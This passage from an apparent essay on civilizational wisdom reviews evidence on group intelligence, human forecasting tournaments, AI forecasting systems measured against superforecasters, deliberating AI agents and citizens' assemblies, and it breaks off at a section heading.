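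Woolley and other colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. It supported a general factor and found that how a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skills did. This is the largest body of data, though some of the researchers had originally proposed the factor. Performance on different group tasks is probably correlated, but how much of the correlation comes from having clever members is still in dispute.

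That dispute matters for anyone who hopes to make groups wiser, because if good teamwork produces the factor, better teamwork might improve a group at many tasks at once. If clever members produce it, the main remedy is to recruit them, which a whole society can't do. Researchers can't settle the question with correlations. They would have to change how randomly chosen groups work and see whether those groups' scores rise on tasks they have not practised.

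### From the laboratory to the five tests

In the groups that clearly improved on independent guesses, members committed to an answer before they heard anyone else's, and no one had much more influence than the others. People who knew more either kept their answers or could give reasons that others could check. The Zurich students also answered privately first and had equal influence, but their groups' averages did not clearly improve, so these conditions are not always enough. It also helped that the questions had definite numerical answers. Nobody has shown that the same arrangements improve a group's judgment about how to weigh liberty against safety.

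Laboratory experiments can pass the tests of gain, persistence and transfer. Those of Becker and of Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues pass the gain test, because the treatment was assigned at random, but not the other two. Participants gave their final answers within minutes of the discussion and were not tested again later, so persistence was not measured. The Buenos Aires results on transfer are discouraging, because discussion improved people's answers to particular questions but not their judgment in general. When they returned to the four questions they had not discussed, the error of their combined answers fell by less than 3%.

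This may matter less for an institution than for a person. A committee that follows a good procedure every time doesn't need its members to remember anything from the last meeting. But the procedure must still work once it has become routine and is used by members who know one another's opinions in advance and have careers at stake. The participants in the experiments were mostly strangers with nothing to gain from a wrong answer. No official acted on their estimates, so these studies can't pass the tests of use and outcome.

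## Forecasting tournaments with human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments test people's judgment on real events over months, whereas the laboratory groups gave their final answers within minutes. They also show who the better judges are, which a society has to know before it can give those people's judgments more weight. The best evidence comes from tournaments that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the intelligence community set up IARPA partly because the community had confidently and mistakenly claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

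Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments the team ran on its own forecasters.

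In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups. Some volunteers received no training, and others took a 45-minute course in either probability or imagining scenarios. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts, and some discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25. In the second year, the project kept the probability course and the teams, and it put its 60 top performers, about 2% of the total, into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. All the volunteers had a university degree and 83% were men, so they were not representative of the public.

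### What training and teams achieved

The scores below are from the second year and cover only questions that stayed open for at least a month. They are on Brier's original scale, where a 50% forecast scores 0.50.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
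| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training reduced the error of people working alone by 8%, and joining a team reduced the error of untrained people by 18%. Trained people in teams had 28% less error than untrained people working alone. The first year's figures were similar, at 10%, 18% and 25%. The superforecasters had about half the error of untrained people working alone, and about a third less error than trained teams.

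A forecaster who always gave a probability of 56% to what actually happened would score about 0.39, like the untrained people working alone. Matching the trained teams would take about 63%, and matching the superforecasters about 69%.

Forecasters could choose their questions, so a low average score might only mean they picked easy ones. Mellers and colleagues therefore also compared each score with other people's scores on the same question, and training, teams and elite teams still helped. People who saw others' forecasts did better than people who saw none, and people who could also discuss them did better still. This is some evidence against the fear that people who talk to one another will copy one another's mistakes. But the project also taught its teams how to explain their forecasts and criticise one another constructively, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from talking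 alone.

Good forecasting methods can still lead to worse scores when something surprising happens. One question was whether a clash with government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as quiet weeks passed. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death, and the question writers counted it. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

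The project also used algorithms to combine the forecasts. The best one weighted some forecasters more heavily than others, discounted older forecasts, and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, a step known as extremizing. A common formula for extremizing turns an average forecast *p* into

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *a* set at 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. Extremizing makes sense when forecasters know different things. If three people start from even odds and each reaches 70% after finding a different, unrelated piece of evidence, someone who had all three pieces should say about 93%. If they had all read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse. The gains in the table don't include the effect of the algorithms, because Mellers and colleagues published those results separately.

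### What the course taught

Chang and colleagues followed the training through all four years. The course never took more than about an hour. Its central lesson was to begin with a comparison class (a set of similar cases) and ask how often the event happens among them. In 2003, about 17% of Middle Eastern countries had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. An analyst who started there could still have concluded that Iraq had them, but would have needed strong evidence to be nearly certain. The course also taught people to revise a forecast as much as new evidence warrants, average independent estimates, use statistical models where they exist, and watch for biases such as overconfidence. Later versions added advice about politics, such as working out who holds power and what they want.

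The probability course reduced error by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth, though the paper's summary gives a range of 6% to 11%. These are good results for an hour of training. One weakness is that Chang and colleagues counted only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. Trained people answered fewer questions than untrained people in the first year, so this rule may have removed different kinds of people from the two groups.

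Training improved forecasters' accuracy, and the gain lasted for a season, since trained forecasters were still ahead after about nine months. The four-year record doesn't show that the effects of one lesson last four years, because the project revised the course along the way. The training also transferred, to some extent, to new questions each year. These ranged from Russian missile tests to a no-fly zone in Syria, but all were about politics or economics, and most resolved within months.

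Experience alone did much less to improve accuracy. Untrained forecasters who returned for a second year were no more accurate than untrained newcomers, and in the third year they did slightly worse (0.36 against 0.33). This is some evidence against the idea that a civilization gains judgment just by living through more events, though two or three years of part-time forecasting is a short time.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Those who cited comparison classes had the best scores, while the political advice was not associated with any improvement. But the forecasters chose which principles to use, and careful people may have been more likely to choose comparison classes.

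### Better judgment or better answering habits

The reanalysis *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (*Psychological Science*, 2024) disputes the conclusion that teams and training improved forecasting ability. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers ability from a person's pattern of answers. The models that best fit the first two years of data included variables other than ability and experimental group. With these variables included, the effects of teams and training on ability mostly vanished or shrank, and some reversed. Traits linked to strategic answering also distinguished superforecasters from everyone else, which makes it hard to tell why they succeeded.

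Strategy could affect a person's score because the project averaged it only over the days on which that person had a forecast in place. Anyone who joined a question late was not scored on the early days, when forecasting was harder. In the table above, the error of untrained people working alone fell from 0.46 in the first week to 0.26 in the last, a larger drop than training and teamwork produced together.

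Mellers and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and found that the benefits remained after adjusting for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated it. Random assignment also limits what a reanalysis can overturn. The groups were alike at the start, so any later difference in their answering habits probably came from the training, and adjusting for that difference can hide a real benefit. Chang and colleagues found some evidence of this in the first year, when trained people made more forecasts per question, which explained part of their advantage.

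How much the objection matters depends on the habit. A government benefits when forecasters revise their estimates as the news changes, but not when they wait until the answer is obvious. It seems safe to say that trained people and teams scored better in these tournaments, but much less safe to say that they became better judges or would judge any better at work.

### Improving forecasters or finding them

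The superforecasters' results reflect several causes at once. The project selected people who had already done well, put them in teams with others like them, and gave them a flattering title. They responded by working much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project could not separate the effect of selection from that of grouping because it put all 60 top performers in elite teams instead of randomly leaving half of them in ordinary ones.

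Skill must have played some part. If the top 2% of forecasters in the first year had only been lucky, they would have fallen back to the average in the second, but they didn't fall back at all. Some of them may still have been lucky, and the benefits of working in an elite team may have made up for it. Chang and colleagues also found that people who were good with numbers, or good at resisting a tempting wrong answer, forecast more accurately, but grit made no clear difference.

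Finding good forecasters probably matters more to a civilization than training everyone, at least for now. A government that wants to know the chance of a war needs only a few dozen good forecasters. Superforecasters led trained teams by 0.09 in the middle weeks, three times the gain from training for people working alone. Even if grouping and effort account for much of that lead, a government must first decide whom to group before it can get those benefits.

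But finding talented forecasters is mostly a one-off gain. Further progress after that has to come from better training, methods or tools, so selection alone can't keep wisdom growing faster. Selection also doesn't change the people who make the decisions. The tournaments did not test whether officials acted on the forecasts, so they can't pass the tests of use and outcome.

### Forecasting catastrophe

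The questions in the first two IARPA tournaments stayed open for 102 days on average, far shorter than the timescales that worry Sagan and Ord. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried longer timescales in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some of them for the year 2100. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The two groups still disagreed at the end, when the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

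Nobody will be able to score those two numbers for a long time, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. So superforecasters' skill carries over to technical subjects, but on these questions it gave them no advantage over people who knew the field.

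Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it was only weakly better than predicting no change and was not shown to beat extending the trend.

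The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to judge whose views about the far future to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy scores and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so the scores can't settle whether 1% or 6% is nearer the truth. There is still no evidence that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to the far future, which is the transfer that matters most for civilizational wisdom. The next large batch of questions, due to be resolved in 2030, will at least show how well people forecast eight years ahead.

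### Why forecasters keep underestimating AI

The tournament's forecasters made their worst mistakes about AI. Four questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when they would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. On average, superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. For the Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. General pessimism about technology therefore can't explain their mistakes about AI.

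The same advances lay behind all four bad misses on AI, so they are closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones. But forecasters kept making that mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast Ajeya Cotra made in January 2026 about the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert would need. The best model at the time managed about five hours, and Cotra expected 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error, and the forecast already looked much too low to Cotra.

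The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved questions, the Millennium Problems. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and that AI forecasters have underestimated AI too.

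In September, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

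One event that forecasters had given a 5% chance would prove little, because such events should happen one time in twenty. But AI progress was faster than almost every panel forecast, and a run of errors in the same direction suggests a blind spot. People do write more about spectacular misses than about successes. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI not to have much effect yet on economic growth or employment. A few people also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, one of the boldest published. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

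The training taught forecasters to start from a comparison class, and that habit may be part of the explanation. A comparison class works well when the future resembles the past. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave most weight to an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Problem. But when asked about the historical record, he noted that the problems had been around for roughly a century on average and that one had been solved. A forecaster who starts from that record needs a lot of evidence to reach a high probability for the next few years. Extending a trend doesn't fully solve the problem either, because forecasters have to decide which trend to extend. Although a recent acceleration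 in progress continued, Todd's estimates often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one because, he says, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the acceleration would last.

Forecasters seem to do worst in the areas where humanity's power is growing fastest, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants wisdom to catch up with power. In the 2022 tournament, the people with the best general forecasting records did worse in those areas than the specialists did.

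The mistake may not show up in the scores. Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2027. He had noticed that the question depended on approval by the Clay Institute, whose rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the prizes for the new proofs were still unclaimed on 3 December 2026. Under the institute's rules, it can't approve them before late 2028. His 2% will therefore earn a nearly perfect score, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. His 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median of about 20%, was a far better warning. A government that saw only the 2%, and didn't know about the approval rule, would have had no warning of what was coming.

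## AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now answer the same kinds of questions as the people in these tournaments, and the best systems are about as accurate as the best people. An AI forecaster is usually a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a series of research steps. Cassi, the top AI system on the ForecastBench leaderboard in July 2026, works roughly like this:

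1. It breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves recent documents and discards irrelevant or outdated ones.
3. Several language models each estimate the probability.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

The instructions to the model can be short. The forecasting website Metaculus has used much the same prompt since 2024 to compare language models. In it, Metaculus tells the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and mentions that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. At least one of Metaculus's own bots finished in the top ten of every tournament in its series until spring 2026, when outside developers' systems took all ten places.

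In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and came back as a probability of 7% with a list of 212 sources. The system reasoned that several hard things would all have to go right, since more than 200 viruses cause colds and few people will regularly use a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have relied on the same facts, and nobody can score their forecasts until 2040.

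### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events.

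In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had already caught up in May on dataset questions, which suit machines because they can largely be answered by looking up past figures. By July, Cassi had also become the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

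If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Bots against professionals

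Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by running tournaments in which AI forecasters, called bots, and a team of professional human forecasters answer some of the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. It formed a bot team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, and combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

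On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*)

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what happened and *h* is the probability that the humans gave. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. At a score of −20, the bots give about 49% to an outcome to which the humans give 60%.

The scores and most of the intervals below come from *FutureEval Spring Results*. The last row comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, with an interval calculated from the published p-value of 0.935.

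| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

For the first four seasons the bots showed no clear improvement relative to the professionals. Then they nearly closed the gap in less than a year. Easier questions may explain part of the change, because two teams' scores can't differ by much when both are nearly certain of the answers. The margin of error in spring 2026 was less than half that of mid-2025, with about as many questions, so the two teams' scores had become more alike.

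The best people still seem to forecast better than the best single bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring 2026, and four of the ten did so in summer, although luck affects individual rankings more than team scores.

Larger teams of bots do not make better forecasts. In summer 2026 the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while all 274 together scored −12.08. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, larger teams did worse, and performance levelled off at around 50 bots. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't cover such teams, because it assumes that all members are equally good. Bots answer hundreds of scored questions in a season, so it's easy to find out which ones are good enough to include.

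### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim that AI systems have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that the human forecasts all date from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they had to answer many questions in little time.

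These are real weaknesses. People in the IARPA tournaments forecast better in teams, so superforecasters working in their usual way might well have scored higher. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published results by early December. Good Judgment expects that a round like the last one would "merely reset the clock".

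The age of the human forecasts matters less now that Metaculus has found that AI systems nearly match fresh ones. In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and pointed out that the professionals there had been winning "by a large margin". They were until 2025, but not in the 2026 results.

Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, and a price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar amounts to a forecast of about 36%. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was given these prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

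In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) asked how much forecasters add to the market price. ForecastBench makes this measurable by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's to adjust for question difficulty, so lower scores are better. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with the market's 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017. Cassi's was −0.022. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for a few of the 527 looking good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have passed the significance test if it had been the only entry tested.

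That test is slightly unfair to the entrants, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, and they had seen only the price from ten days earlier. But most of them did no better than the older price either. ForecastBench converts scores to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculates that submitting the older price would score about 71, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than that. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

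ForecastBench also runs some basic models, which lack the research tools that other entrants may use, with and without the market price. Without the price, they typically scored 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With it, they typically scored 68.1, which is lower than they would have scored by copying the price exactly.

Copying market prices can't explain why Cassi matched the superforecasters, because they saw the prices too. The objection matters more for what the scores mean to a government, which often needs forecasts on questions that no market covers. A system that can improve a good price by a few points may be much less impressive without a price to start from.

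*Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test that supports the same conclusion. An AI system forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions did as well as the market but no better, and it cited market prices as a main source in its explanations. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. This shows some independent judgment by the superforecasters, though Good Judgment chose the example. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved the Brier score on that single question by only 0.0064.

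### When AI agents confer

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them. Developers can also have the systems debate first, as the groups in Buenos Aires did. Two of the researchers behind those experiments co-wrote *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), which tested this with three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models forecast 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup, first alone and then in groups of three that exchanged short messages until they agreed.

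The average of the groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of the independent forecasts for 31 of the 44 events. It was statistically indistinguishable from the price on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. This is surprising because the models could not search the web and their training data ended at least eleven months before the tournament. But the favourite won 35 of the 44 events, and one tournament is a small sample.

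In separate tasks, estimating the number of discs in a jar and reviewing scientific papers, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also formed groups from three copies of one model. Discussion didn't help these groups, but it did help groups of different models, which in the jar task gained more from arguing than from only seeing one another's estimates. Even a mixed group didn't always beat its best member. Google's model alone was more accurate than the groups on the World Cup and the jar, and Anthropic's was the most accurate on the papers. Deliberation is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best for a task, but someone who does know is better off using it alone.

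Copies of one model can benefit from discussion if they start with different evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave every agent the half of the documents most relevant to a question and divided the rest among them. The agents then exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities.

A simple model shows why this could help. Let ρ be the share of the evidence that all agents see, and suppose that shared and private evidence are equally noisy. The correlation between two agents' errors is then

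ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

When the agents see all the same evidence, the correlation is 1 and averaging their forecasts does not improve them. When they share half the evidence, the correlation falls to 0.5. The formula for correlated votes given earlier then makes five agents equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, so averaging gives a modest gain before the agents discuss anything.

The method had 13% less error than the best alternative on 250 questions from Polymarket, and 18% less on 231 questions from another benchmark. Its last step moves the agents' average forecast towards 30%, because language models tend to overestimate how likely events are. Li and colleagues chose the size of that adjustment using the Polymarket questions, so the 18% figure is more trustworthy. Most of the gain from deliberation disappeared when all agents saw the same documents.

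Stasser and Titus's student groups did worse when information was divided among their members, because facts that only one member knew often went unmentioned. In the AI experiment, when an agent cited a document, the others received all of it, so one citation was enough to share a fact that only one agent had known. People could adopt a similar rule, although a committee would take much longer to read the documents.

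### Forecasts that could guide a decision

Nearly all these tests use ordinary forecasts, which estimate whether something will happen. For a decision, people need to know what would happen under each option. Alexander illustrates the difference with an American election:

- *Ordinary:* Will the Democrats win?
- *Conditional:* If the Democrats win, will the economy be bad the year after?
- *Causal:* Would a Democratic win make the economy worse?

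Conditional and causal questions are easy to confuse, and they can have very different answers. Suppose that the economy before the election is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it's weak, the Democrats have a 75% chance of winning, and there is a 70% chance that the economy will be bad a year later, whoever wins. If it's strong, those chances are 25% and 30%. The chance of a bad economy after each result is then

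Democrats win: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

Republicans win: 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

Both conditional forecasts are correct, even though the winner has no effect on the economy. A voter who thought the winner caused the 20-point difference would blame the Democrats for a slump that helped to elect them. A government needs causal forecasts because it could make the same mistake about its own policies, which it often adopts in response to trouble that has already begun.

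Prediction markets can't settle bets on causal questions, because nobody observes what the other party would have done, but a forecaster can get closer to a causal answer by taking background conditions into account. In the example, separate forecasts for a weak and a strong economy would show that the election result makes no difference. Ten yes-or-no background factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, although no study has tested how well it works. The method also depends on listing the right factors. If the state of the economy is left out, the other nine factors won't correct the error.

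In a test in about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander for his November 2026 article expected AI to improve gradually on conditional questions as it gets smarter. They would not guess whether it was already better at them than an average smart person, but they thought it was still worse than top superforecasters.

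To test causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build rival societies over thousands of years. Researchers can save a game and replay it many times from the same point, which gives the true probability of each outcome. They can also change one thing in the saved game, such as whether a city builds a wall, and see how the probabilities shift. That shift is the causal effect a forecaster should have predicted.

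Historians cannot rerun the real world in this way. But a game has fixed rules that the AI may know from its training data, whereas people disagree about what causes what in politics. Even if both settings show the same gap between ordinary and conditional forecasts, AI systems could find causal questions easier in Freeciv than in real life, so a bad result in the game would be more informative than a good one.

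### The price of a forecast

Within two years, the bots improved enough against professional forecasters to pass the test of gain, at least for an institution that had no good forecasters before. The results were close again in a second season with new questions, which is an early sign that the gain will persist. The weak results on conditional questions count against transfer, as does the tendency of AI forecasters to underestimate AI progress.

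Parity also means the best available forecasts are probably not much more accurate than they were when only people made them. The main change is that they cost far less. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks to answer his question about colds. A town council or a small charity can now afford the kind of advice that only a few large institutions used to buy.

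For wisdom to keep growing faster, accuracy would also have to keep improving. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. The results so far can't show whether they are right, because a system that has just matched people could be about to overtake them or could have reached its limit. Astral Codex Ten predicts a decisive answer within two years.

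Even much better forecasts would change little if nobody used them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. He works with Preseen, and a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He thinks a single probability does little to help people make a decision, because they also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely. AI systems can answer these questions quickly, which may make their forecasts easier to use than those of a human panel.

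Alexander's reaction is a reason for doubt. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow AI, a cause his movement had recently put its money and energy into. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was probably outside the range in which such systems are reliable, and kept his hopes. He may have been right, but he noticed that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his view of the world.

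None of the tournaments and benchmarks recorded whether a forecast changed anyone's decision, so we don't yet know whether the forecasts pass the tests of use and outcome. At $8 per forecast, a trial would be affordable. Researchers could give forecasts to randomly chosen government departments and see whether those departments decided differently from the rest.

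## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Governments can use forecasts to estimate how likely a policy is to work, but not to decide whether its benefits justify the burdens it places on people. Supporters of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls think ordinary people can judge this well if they have time, good information and others to disagree with. Governments increasingly ask them to do so. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 such exercises between 1979 and 2023 in 28 member countries, most of them rich democracies. More than 80,000 people chosen by lot took part.

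The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. It has five steps:

1. Researchers survey a random sample of the public.
2. They bring these people together, usually for a long weekend, and give them briefing material that advisers from opposing sides have checked for balance.
3. Participants discuss the issues in small groups. A moderator brings out the arguments on each side and keeps quiet about his or her own opinion.
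4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who hold different views.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in private. Where possible, a control group that took no part in the discussions answers it too.

The groups don't vote or try to agree. Fishkin expects this, together with the balanced material, to prevent the group polarization that occurred among like-minded people in Boulder and Colorado Springs.

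A citizens' assembly aims to produce a joint recommendation. It usually has around 100 members, who meet over several weekends and vote at the end. The organisers typically invite thousands of people and draw lots among those who accept, so that the members match the population in age, sex and region. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Chwalisz recommends at least four full days of meetings and a public promise from the authority to respond. Assemblies rarely have a control group, so most of the evidence about how deliberation affects people comes from deliberative polls.

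### What changes in a weekend, and what lasts

In September 2019, 523 registered American voters met in Dallas to discuss 47 policy proposals at an event called America in One Room, while a control group of 844 only answered questionnaires. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals and, compared with the control group, moved closer together or ended on the same side on 20 of them. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply for legal status fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

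The participants also became less hostile towards the other party, while the control group hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans warmed from 19 to 33, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats warmed from 20 to 35.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that most of these effects had faded ten months later. Compared with the control group, participants no longer showed a clear change in their policy opinions, and much of the hostility had returned. But in October 2020 they planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group.

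Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". The participants followed the campaign more closely, had more confidence in their own opinions, and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Yet the awakening explains little of the gap. A 24-point difference in Biden's lead is equivalent to 12 voters in every 100 switching to him from Trump. The analysis traces only about two points to changes of opinion over the weekend, and finds no significant effect on the planned choice of candidate through the other elements of the awakening. A statistical model also predicted most participants' choices from what they had said before the weekend, and its errors were mainly for people with middling views. Part of the gap may therefore have existed before anyone reached Dallas. In any case, a swing towards one candidate isn't evidence of better judgment.

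A later poll on election rules had more lasting effects. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up reports that support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions after prison rose from 50% to 65% and was 58% three months later. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters at polling stations rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%. However, the lab lists only proposals on which a significant change lasted, so these figures can't show how much of a typical change lasts.

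### A lottery in Tanzania

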